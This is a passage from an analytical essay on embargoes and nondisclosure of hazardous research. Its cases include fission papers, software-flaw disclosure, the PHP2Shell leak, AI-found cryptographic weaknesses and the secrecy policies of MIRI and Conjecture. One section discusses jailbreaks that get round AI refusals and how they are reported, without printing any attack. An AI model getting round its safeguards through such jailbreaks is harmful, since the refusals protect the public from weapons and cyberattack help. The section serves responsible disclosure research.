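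Countries affected by an epidemic cannot wait for a committee, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. This seems right for public health, although it would open the data just when interest in the pathogen was highest. They also think all countries with major biology laboratories would eventually need similar rules, because open data crosses borders easily.

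### Leaks

Each additional user makes a leak more likely, just as each additional group that holds a result makes publication more likely. If each approved researcher independently had a 1% chance per year of losing a file or passing it on, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 20 researchers and 87% with 200. The 1% figure is invented, but a nondisclosure agreement gives less protection as a scheme grows. A steward can sue someone who breaks the agreement but cannot recover every copy.

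One alternative is to let researchers work on the data without taking it away. In a *trusted research environment*, approved users run their code on a secure computer system, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work with patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. The environment would need much more computing power to train large AI models, and would have to stop users from taking away a model that had absorbed the sensitive data. Staff would need to recognise biological hazards as well as breaches of privacy.

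Stewards can also log who opens each file and watermark the files to trace leaks. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that current watermarks may not survive editing, and that someone could plant a false one to frame another user.

Sharing information with governments carries a different risk. One expert RAND consulted said information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even if the owner shares it only with people who need to know. But a government may still need the details to protect the public, as the CDC did with the botulinum strain. The steward could give officials only the part they need.

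### The cost of stewardship

The organisation in NTI's case study that resembles IBBIS had already spent staff time on its scheme and expected to spend more verifying each user. US national laboratories told NTI they had the computers, lawyers and vetting staff for such work, but few universities have all of these. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms and to offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access responsibly. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress pay to build a secure environment for small laboratories, with user fees helping to keep it running.

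Delays arise easily in existing schemes. Biohub's *Request for Research Access* tells applicants who want to work with restricted biological material on its AI platform that a review may take up to 30 days. PhysioNet, which gives vetted researchers access to medical data, warned in *Delays in reviewing applications for credentialed access* (2026) that staffing changes in one research group were likely to cause significant delays. An endowment like the one for IBBIS keeps a scheme running when a grant ends, but the steward also needs enough trained reviewers to cover for those who leave.

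## Delaying publication for a fixed time or until a danger has passed

A steward can keep most readers away from a result indefinitely. Under an embargo everyone gets to read it eventually, so people argue mainly about when. An embargo can end in three ways:

- on a date, like Google DeepMind's six-month hold on some papers
- on an event, such as a repair, a countermeasure or the end of a war
- on whichever of these comes first

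A fixed end date for an embargo is easy to check, and it lets an author tell a hiring committee when the paper will be out, but the danger may last longer. An embargo tied to an event follows the danger more closely, although someone has to notice when the event happens. Arnon's team, for example, was waiting for an antitoxin to its botulinum toxin when one already existed. The event may also depend on someone who would prefer that the paper never appear, such as a company that is slow to repair its product. Adding a fixed end date gives that company a reason to make the repair sooner.

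### Fission research, 1939 to 1946

In January 1939 German chemists published evidence that they had split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, realised that if each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was likely to look for those neutrons, and suggested that physicists might have to keep such results out of print.

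Joliot-Curie's group found the neutrons and published in *Nature* on 18 March. Two groups at Columbia University, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's, had found them too. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, which recorded the date of receipt, and asked the journal not to print them yet. Szilard's allies then proposed a wider agreement to the French. Authors would submit papers as usual, journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in friendly countries would exchange manuscripts privately.

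The French replied in early April that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because the American press already knew about related work. The Columbia papers went into print. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and two days later a chemist in Hamburg wrote to the German military about nuclear explosives. The French refusal alone had ended the plan, although British physicists had seemed willing to cooperate.

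A second attempt, in 1940, succeeded. The physicist Gregory Breit proposed that American journals submit to a form of censorship, and the National Research Council set up a committee to review papers in any field of military interest. When editors had doubts about a paper on fission, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small panel and told the editors the panel's decision. Nobody was legally obliged to take part. The Smyth Report of 1945 called the arrangement very successful, and added that papers soon dwindled to almost nothing because most American physicists had moved into war work.

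Since Szilard's appeal, the war had made the danger obvious, and two of the French group's leading members had fled to Britain when Germany invaded France. The committee also controlled access to journals, which physicists needed to reach the whole field before they could post preprints without asking an editor.

The silence probably slowed the German project a little. Fermi's group withheld a favourable measurement of graphite as a reactor material, while German physicists, who had obtained a worse result, relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much that mattered. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

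In 1946 the *Physical Review* began printing papers it had held since before the United States entered the Second World War. They included letters by Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley on the discovery of plutonium, which the journal had received in early 1941. It printed the letters with their dates of receipt and a note that the authors had voluntarily withheld them until the end of the war.

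The date of receipt protected the authors' priority because it came from the journal, which had no stake in who was first. The journal had also held the text since 1941, so no one could suspect that the authors had added what they learned later. Seaborg shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Edwin McMillan, another author of the first letter, for their work on elements heavier than uranium.

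The authors lost five years of citations, which a date of receipt could not restore. They needed citations less than a researcher would today, because many potential employers were working on the same secret project and already knew their work. After the war, officials still had to clear papers on nuclear subjects, and much of the wartime research stayed classified.

### How software flaws are disclosed

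People who find security flaws in software have made the short embargo routine. Their procedure, *coordinated disclosure*, usually has five steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's developer.
2. The finder sets a deadline, or the two sides agree on one.
3. The developer writes and tests a repair, and may warn others whose products contain the same code.
4. The developer releases the repair with a public notice, which normally names the finder.
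5. The finder publishes the technical details, sometimes after a further delay so that users can install the repair.

When a flaw affects many companies, a neutral coordinator can help. The best-known, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988. It normally publishes the flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists.

The procedure delays researchers by only a few months, after which they have a dated public notice with their name on it, followed by a paper or conference talk if the work merits one. The developer cannot suppress the finding by doing nothing.

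Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has made the deadline unusually strict. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, the dates work as follows:

| Type of flaw | Time allowed for a repair | Details if the developer meets the deadline | Details if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 days | 30 days after the repair | At the deadline |
| Already used by attackers | 7 days | 30 days after the repair | At the deadline |

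A developer that has almost finished a repair can ask for a short extension, up to 14 days for an ordinary flaw. In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces, within a week of each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details at that stage. Companies that build on the product then know to expect a repair, though attackers also learn which product to examine.

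Developers have mostly kept to the deadlines. Project Zero reported in 2022 that they had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws (93%) it sent them under the 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier, and only one flaw that year went past both the deadline and the extension. Most of these reports went to large companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google itself, which have security staff and reason to avoid bad publicity.

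Smaller developers are slower to repair flaws. More than half of the repairs in Lbath and colleagues' sample would have missed a 90-day deadline. Small teams are also receiving more reports because AI tools now find flaws easily. In late 2025 the volunteers behind FFmpeg, a widely used video library, complained that Google was reporting flaws found by its AI and setting a deadline without providing repairs or money.

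Because of AI, overloaded developers need more time, but waiting 90 days protects users less than it used to, since a flaw that several people find in the same week will not stay secret that long. A longer deadline would mainly help developers whose flaw an attacker has also found. It seems better to send a proposed repair with the report, which shortens the developer's work, and to keep the deadline for cases where the developer does not respond.

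### The PHP embargo of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs most of the world's websites. In October 2026 its maintainers were preparing fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Everyone who knew about the flaws was supposed to keep them secret until 11 a.m. New York time on Thursday 22 October.

Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes how news of the flaws leaked on 20 October, two days early. An anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News and soon disappeared, but other people had already copied it to social media. Someone also leaked a screenshot of a tool for exploiting one of the flaws. The security company watchTowr then confirmed publicly that the flaws were real, and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day.

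Some breaches of the embargo were accidental and others deliberate. The forum user in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* had not known of any restriction. Chainguard, which supplies security-hardened software, chose to give its customers the fixes before the embargo ended, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports did not hold up. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported the same day that the first attempts to exploit the flaws dated from 17 October.

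If Arghire is right, the embargo had already failed by then and was keeping the flaws secret mainly from defenders. Even so, a company that releases a fix early protects its own customers but puts everyone else at risk, because attackers can find the flaws by comparing the old code with the new. The members of an embargo need to agree in advance what counts as evidence of an attack and who can then end the embargo for everyone at once.

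The leak also spread bad advice. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details that website owners needed. People shared a change of settings as the solution, and hardly anyone mentioned the temporary measure that would have worked. The people who knew better could not correct the rumours because they were still under the embargo. A short statement prepared beforehand, with instructions but no explanation, would have let them do so.

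In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether the episode had been an emergency or an overreaction. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites, partly for fear that attackers using AI would outpace the repairs. Attack attempts multiplied soon after the release. But SC Media UK reported that by 26 October the known successful attacks had hit decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, and that nobody had reported mass exploitation. The embargo provided less secrecy than its members had planned, but it lasted long enough for the repairs to be almost ready when the news broke.

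Another delay may have done more harm than the leak. According to the headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, a small team of maintainers had known about a bug since 2024. They may not have understood how serious it was, and they had no outside finder or deadline to make them investigate.

### An embargo for failures of AI safeguards

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a *jailbreak* is a way around those refusals. As with a software flaw, the developer can often fix a jailbreak once someone reports it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that people who find jailbreaks have no equivalent of coordinated disclosure to rely on.

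OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only researchers they accept can take part. Participants must sign nondisclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covers even problems it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests, and received only an automated reply.

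These agreements are embargoes with no end date. They remove the public credit that makes coordinated disclosure attractive, so some researchers publish on social media instead, which is the worst result for safety. Anthropic runs a more open programme for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic set this up after the US government had reportedly suspended access to one of its models over such risks. They suspect that this programme is more open because of outside pressure rather than the level of danger.

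They want all developers to accept reports throughout the year and publish their standards for judging severity. Nondisclosure agreements would still cover harmful outputs and the exact text of a jailbreak. But researchers could tell governments and other affected companies immediately, and could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take over, grading each report, notifying every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and imposing a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish under their own name, pay them a reward from a developer-supported fund, and release statistics on how long repairs took.

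Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both found or tested for jailbreaks and would gain from the system they propose, but their complaint about endless nondisclosure agreements is easy to verify from the terms they quote. How long an embargo should last is less clear. They ask for a "reasonable time to fix" and mention past embargoes of a few months. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If Google is right about some jailbreaks, a fixed deadline would mean publishing attacks that still work. Fixes also can't reach every copy of a model that anyone can download, because its developers cannot repair the copies already in use. Publishing only a general description at the deadline, as the proposal's rules on nondisclosure agreements imply,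 would reduce both problems.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are harder to repair than a jailbreak or a flaw in PHP. They lie in the mathematics, so patching a single program cannot remove them. Organisations worldwide have to replace the affected methods with the newer *post-quantum* standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers.

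#### Who knew first

AI companies told the US government about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption months before the public learned of it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks with the Trump administration began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, that their progress was unexpectedly fast. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

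AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic found a weakness in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. If the report is right, OpenAI, working separately, rediscovered the weakness about a month after Anthropic found it. Most other groups would probably need longer, because both companies were using very powerful unreleased models.

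By late November there were rumours of a breakthrough. On 30 November Schneier (2026) noted in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a new body of specialists, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had offered to review any such results found by AI. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and urged operators of national security systems to move to the new standards immediately. VandeHei writes that this warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. Three days after the warning, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs.

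#### What they withheld, and what people guessed

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods, the dates, the names of the algorithms and the identities of the models that found the weaknesses. They also tightened security around their strongest models and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. Without those safeguards, withholding a paper would achieve little, because a customer could ask the same model for the result.

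The public also does not know how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government would say whether the weaknesses merely undermine some mathematical assumptions or break the methods completely. Without this information, people online made increasingly dire guesses, including that banks and large parts of the internet would be exposed within weeks. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value. The US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to calm people by saying there was no immediate and widespread threat.

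Specialists made a better guess within a day. The NSA had published advice on which algorithms organisations should look for first, and Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, inferred from the list that the problem lay in elliptic-curve cryptography, a very common family of methods. Other cryptographers narrowed it down to P-256, a widely used method in that family. Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him the same, but stressed that cryptographers call a method broken even when it is only weaker than expected. The companies have not confirmed any of this.

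The NSA could hardly have avoided the hint. Organisations cannot replace everything at once, so they need to know where to start, and anyone who sees a list of priorities can infer where the weakness is. A software company can release a fix without explaining it, but here everyone who uses the internet is a defender and has to do much of the work. The secrecy therefore probably hid the methods better than it hid the target. An idea hazard remains, because a capable group now has a good reason to look in a particular place.

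On 30 November Anthropic had openly published a different result, about the lattice mathematics behind some of the post-quantum methods. It described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Nobody could use the attack, so publishing it let other cryptographers check the work at little risk. But two announcements about AI and cryptography in one week added to the confusion, and Johnson called the whole process "messy and confusing".

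#### Disclosure or delay?

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, wants the findings published so that independent experts can analyse them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic加强最强模型管控，不公开密码学研究方法* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal story, reports his view that openness, not vagueness, improves security. He expects other researchers to reproduce the results soon with unrestricted AI systems, and thinks some may already have.

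Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer who used to work at Apple and Cloudflare, agrees that others may be able to reproduce the results with existing AI. He still thinks temporary secrecy is useful because it gives defenders time and could reduce the harm. The two therefore disagree more about the value of a short delay than about how long the secret will last.

Sullivan has the better argument for the first few months. Large companies can make real progress in that time, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their most critical systems before mid-2027. Outside experts could check the mathematics privately in the meantime. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, had confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. The companies' statement does not mention the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which would be an obvious choice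 for a review independent of any government.

Schneier's argument grows stronger with time. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), the US and Britain aim to move to the new standards by the start of 2031. Freely downloadable models have matched closed ones on security tests after about eight months. If attackers needed eight months on average and defenders four years, the limit derived earlier implies that defenders would finish first at most one time in seven. Those inputs are rough, and an unreleased model may be more than eight months ahead. But if an embargo lasted until everyone had moved, the secret would almost certainly get out before it ended.

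An embargo also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. New encryption will not protect those copies, so the information's owners would benefit from knowing soon how exposed they are.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports responsible disclosure for discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026). But she opposes slowing the research itself, because decades of open attack and review have made cryptography strong and nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. Both sides could accept this distinction. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in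 public confidence in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her article in a statement, would also benefit if the government did not interfere with their research.

#### From a delay in publishing to a pause in research

The government may not accept that distinction. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, says the NSA is considering three rules for AI companies. Staff doing sensitive cryptography would need US security clearances, the agency would see significant findings first, and the companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Its sources said Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October and Google in November, both at the NSA's request, and that OpenAI had paused too.

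The first look would make the voluntary review of the 1980s mandatory. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. But Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters.

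A clearance rule could be especially hard on foreign researchers, who might lose access to their own work, as Wheatley reports. An author under an embargo at least keeps the draft and can prepare for its release. Wheatley adds that Anthropic's researchers were reportedly very frustrated by the pause and worried that Chinese laboratories would catch up. Schneier thought that a halt at OpenAI would help for only a few months, until freely available models became good enough.

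Neither the pause nor the secrecy has a public end date. The companies could turn the secrecy into an embargo by announcing that they will publish as soon as one of three things happens: a fixed date arrives, an agreed share of important systems has moved to the new standards, or credible evidence emerges that someone else has found the same weakness. The third condition matters most when rediscovery is fast, because once someone else has found the weakness, secrecy would mainly keep defenders ignorant. Someone other than the companies would have to judge whether the evidence was credible. The companies could also give a dated copy of the manuscript to a journal or reviewer to hold now, as the Berkeley chemists did in 1941, so that their researchers would keep priority if someone else published first.

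## Nondisclosure by default at AI alignment organisations

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic findings but kept publishing other work. Some organisations that study AI alignment have gone further and adopted nondisclosure by default. They mainly fear that a result meant to make AI safer could help other developers build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them.

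### Why alignment results can be hazardous

Methods that make an AI system do what people want often make it more useful too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety. AI companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots, which brought in far more money for developing stronger models.

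The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was one of the first organisations to work on alignment. MIRI (2018) thought it would be very difficult to tell in advance which alignment insights were safe to publish, and used two older ideas to explain why. An insight like interval arithmetic would be safe to publish widely. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows the user how large the error can be but doesn't make computers any faster. An insight like probability theory might also lead to more powerful AI. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it to invent the machine-learning methods that can.

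This hazard is hard to manage with tiered access. A steward for the H5N1 papers could have tried to distinguish vaccine researchers from people who wanted to cause harm. But the company that most needs an alignment insight to make its models safe may also be the one best able to use it to make them more capable.

The argument is also much vaguer than a claim that a particular attacker lacks a particular method. Almost any deep idea might lead to something dangerous in ten years, so a reviewer who accepted the argument without limits would never release anything. MIRI acknowledged that the risk depends on how far away powerful AI is. If existing methods were already close to producing it, other developers would have little time to turn MIRI's ideas into new capabilities, and most of the ideas' value would come from applying them directly to current systems.

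### MIRI's policy of 2018

In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and control than neural networks trained in the usual way. On 22 November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the "most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to worries about dangerous AI research.

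MIRI feared that publishing its research would advance AI capabilities, but it also thought its ideas were too unfinished to be of much use to others. Nate Soares, then the executive director, compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Explaining MIRI's ideas to a wide audience would also take time from research that it considered urgent.

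The most unusual reason MIRI gave was that staff who expected to publish their ideas were avoiding whole lines of thought because they had not yet checked where those might lead. Researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and judge its danger only before releasing it to outsiders.

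Other researchers found this plausible. In the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), David Manheim wrote that people in biosecurity faced a similar problem, because discussing how to prevent an attack could give someone the idea for one. But MIRI's evidence came from its own researchers' impressions, and secrecy is not the only difference between a retreat and an ordinary week. MIRI (2020) later wrote that much of the energy of research retreats presumably came from their novelty and short duration. Secrecy may also have helped, but nobody compared secret retreats with equally novel open ones.

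### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed five costs in its announcement and expected them to be substantial:

- It would be harder to attract and assess new researchers.
- Outside researchers would make slower progress without its insights.
- It would get less feedback from visitors and scientists elsewhere.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

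MIRI planned to work hard on the hiring problem and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders. It expected to bear the other three drawbacks in full, and said they were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier.

The evidence on hiring is mixed. In December 2019 MIRI (2019) reported that it had doubled its alignment research team in two years, though about half of that period came before the announcement. Some recruits did not want to work in secret. Hubinger wrote in *What I’ll be doing at MIRI* that he had agreed an exception making his research public by default, because he thought it important to collaborate with the wider field. A commenter on his post said the policy was meant to relieve researchers of pressure to decide about publication too early, not to overrule their considered judgement. If MIRI applied it that way, the policy was less strict than the announcement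 suggested.

Students who had not yet joined any organisation could not negotiate an exception. One commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were already reading its work to learn the field and see whether they were suited to it. Another, who was planning a dissertation on a related subject, expected to be frustrated if it only duplicated what MIRI had already found. General reading lists would not have helped this student, who needed to know about the unpublished results.

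MIRI's fundraising fell in the second campaign after it announced its nondisclosure policy, but the policy was only one possible cause. The first campaign after the announcement raised $951,817 against a main target of $500,000, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). A year later, MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported a total of $601,120 against a goal of $1 million. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the secrecy or could not evaluate the organisation without more published work. But MIRI listed seven other possible causes, including low cryptocurrency prices, changes in US tax law and fewer donation-matching schemes. It also received no gift above $100,000 in that campaign, and a few large donors had always strongly affected the total.

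Larger funders kept MIRI going. By December 2020, it had received about $6.4 million for the year, including $4.38 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and it did not hold a winter fundraiser. A major funder can ask for a private briefing, while a $500 donor has to rely on public information. Even Open Philanthropy had been unimpressed by some of MIRI's earlier work, and had increased its support partly because of a published paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Under the 2018 policy, a similar result might have stayed internal and not influenced funders.

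### What the failure of the programme can show

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main project. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to different research. MIRI has since shifted its main effort to policy and public communication.

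The failure of one very ambitious secret project is weak evidence that secrecy reduces the chance of success. Suppose such a project has a 10% chance of success if its researchers publish, and that secrecy either makes no difference or halves that chance to 5%. A secret project would fail 90% of the time if secrecy makes no difference and 95% of the time if it halves the chance. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the failure should therefore raise the probability that secrecy is harmful from 50% to only about 51%.

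Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because of MIRI's mistakes in carrying it out, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the underlying theory. He did not list secrecy as a cause, but it could have contributed to the mistakes or theoretical flaws, since outside experts sometimes notice problems that a small team has missed. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because the announcement of the failure described the project only in general terms.

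More openness might not have brought useful criticism. Before 2018, few academics or companies paid much attention to MIRI's public work, and some of the outside researchers who did engage with it doubted that it would succeed but could not prove that it would fail. MIRI concluded from this that it was losing little by publishing less. That argument is reasonable for the average paper but weaker for a project that took several years and much of the organisation's effort. A few carefully chosen critics, bound by confidentiality, could have examined the project at little risk.

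The failure counts more heavily against MIRI's own 2018 prediction that the policy would cause a "significant net speed-up" in its research. Two years later, MIRI cited slow progress as one reason for abandoning the project. This does not refute the prediction, since the work might have gone even more slowly in public. Still, the policy was supposed to justify its substantial drawbacks by producing important insights faster, and there is no public sign that it did.

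When researchers publish an unsuccessful approach, others can avoid repeating it or spot a way to repair it. Secrecy also prevents this, whatever the reason the project failed. *A quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* complains that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed or why. The end of a project is a good time to reconsider its secrecy, because the team no longer needs protection from distraction. Parts of an abandoned approach could still be hazardous and might have to stay private, but a description of the main dead ends would often be safe.

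While a secret programme was running, outsiders also had no good way to tell whether it was promising or had found nothing worth publishing. MIRI deserves credit for admitting in 2019 that its concrete results were disappointing, and for announcing the failure a year later. A less candid organisation could have kept raising money for years.

### What former staff said about secrecy

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described its secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She left before the 2018 announcement, but recalled that MIRI had already become very secretive after its leaders began to expect human-level AI sooner. She learned almost nothing about the secret projects many of her colleagues were working on. She remembered researchers being told not to ask one another what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that a secret project existed.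 They could instead describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

If Taylor's account is accurate, MIRI in 2017 was losing one of the main benefits it later claimed for its policy, since researchers cannot share ideas freely with colleagues who are not allowed to ask about them. The executive would also have had to understand every project well enough to notice connections between them. MIRI may have relaxed the practice by the time it announced the policy, but she could not have seen whether it had.

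She also said people had discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, because they thought public discussion of the question could make it arrive sooner. This suggests that a rule about technical results can extend to other subjects when staff are unsure of its limits. Some people who knew the organisation thought many of its researchers found it easier to say nothing than to keep track of what they were allowed to say.

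Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them but had misunderstood some of their conversations. His example concerned a plan for using advanced AI, not secrecy between colleagues. In a later discussion, published with *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He seems to have disputed her interpretations more than her basic account of the secrecy.

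In the same discussion, Taylor doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, and noted that MIRI had published much less of value since 2017. She acknowledged that her disillusionment might have affected this judgement, and she had left before most of the private research took place. Her testimony is therefore useful for understanding what it was like to work under the rules in 2017, but it can't settle how good the later research was.

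### Conjecture's procedure

Conjecture, an AI alignment company in London, published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022. The policy assigns decisions about releases to particular people, whereas MIRI had explained its reasons for nondisclosure at length but said little about who would decide. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of powerful AI, and explicitly excludes information that would merely damage the company's reputation.

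Each project belongs to one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals on a written list | Everyone on the project and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Specified groups, such as the company or another laboratory | Everyone on the project agrees, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve |
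| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and the company cannot reverse it |

The *coordinator* has access to every secret and private project. In 2022 this was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. A project moves through the system as follows:

1. The coordinator and the project's leader discuss what it covers, what already exists in writing, who knows about it and who needs to know. Any new technical or conceptual project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities should start as secret.
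2. If the project is not public, they create an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts the members may share more widely. They move existing files to a restricted folder.
3. A member of a secret project who wants to bring in someone new asks the leader, then gives the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settles any disagreement and can veto even a unanimous choice.
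4. To publish, the members follow the approval rules in the table.
5. Anyone who deliberately leaks information loses their job, including senior leaders. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, unless the coordinator is the suspect, in which case a deputy does.
6. Every quarter the whole company discusses the policy, and project leaders check that their access documents are up to date.

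Conjecture used simple arithmetic to justify keeping the lists short, even among its own staff. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^30, or about 74%. It falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. By the same calculation, if each person's chance is 95%, cutting a list from 30 people to five raises the chance that all of them keep the secrets from 21% to 77%. These figures assume that people leak independently.

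The company grouped secrets by project because people find it easier to remember one restricted project than 100 restricted facts. Grouping them this way keeps some harmless details secret along with the hazardous ones. The access document lets members agree in advance on what they can say, which would have made matters clearer for Taylor and her colleagues.

Approval by outsiders is the most valuable part of the procedure because they have less reason to hide the company's failures or protect its lead. Conjecture suggested four well-known alignment researchers as possible reviewers, including Yudkowsky and Hubinger, but was still looking for willing reviewers. All four came from a small field with many shared assumptions. A reviewer from computer security or another science might have been better at noticing exaggerated hazards.

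The rules on release strongly favour secrecy. Every member of a project has to agree, so each new member can also block a harmless paper, even before the outsiders vote. Researchers also depend on a chief executive who has many other duties and may be slow to answer. A deadline for replies would have been an easy improvement.

Conjecture told staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible and to keep it out of messages and documents. This makes leaks less likely, but it may be the worst rule for researchers who want credit later, because they may lack the kind of dated record of priority that protected the Berkeley chemists.

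Conjecture recognised that secrecy would be hard on its staff. Many were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, often by talking about their projects. The company thought stress and isolation would also make leaks more likely. It considered ensuring that nobody worked only on secret projects, and adding a trusted friend to a project's list so that they knew about it in outline. But it promised neither, and it preferred not to hire people who had trouble keeping secrets.

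There appears to be no public account of how well the policy worked or whether Conjecture still follows it. When Conjecture published it, one reader asked for an update after six months and joked that the company might be unable to give one without leaking something. Conjecture could have reported how many projects it had at each level, how many had changed level and how long the decisions took, without describing any project.

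### Publication norms in the wider field

In February 2019, three months after MIRI announced its policy, OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2. It released them in stages and published the last in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Leahy, then a student, had partly reproduced the model and planned to publish his version, but decided against it after talking to researchers at OpenAI and MIRI. His decision shows that private persuasion can work when the person who rediscovers a result is known and willing to listen.

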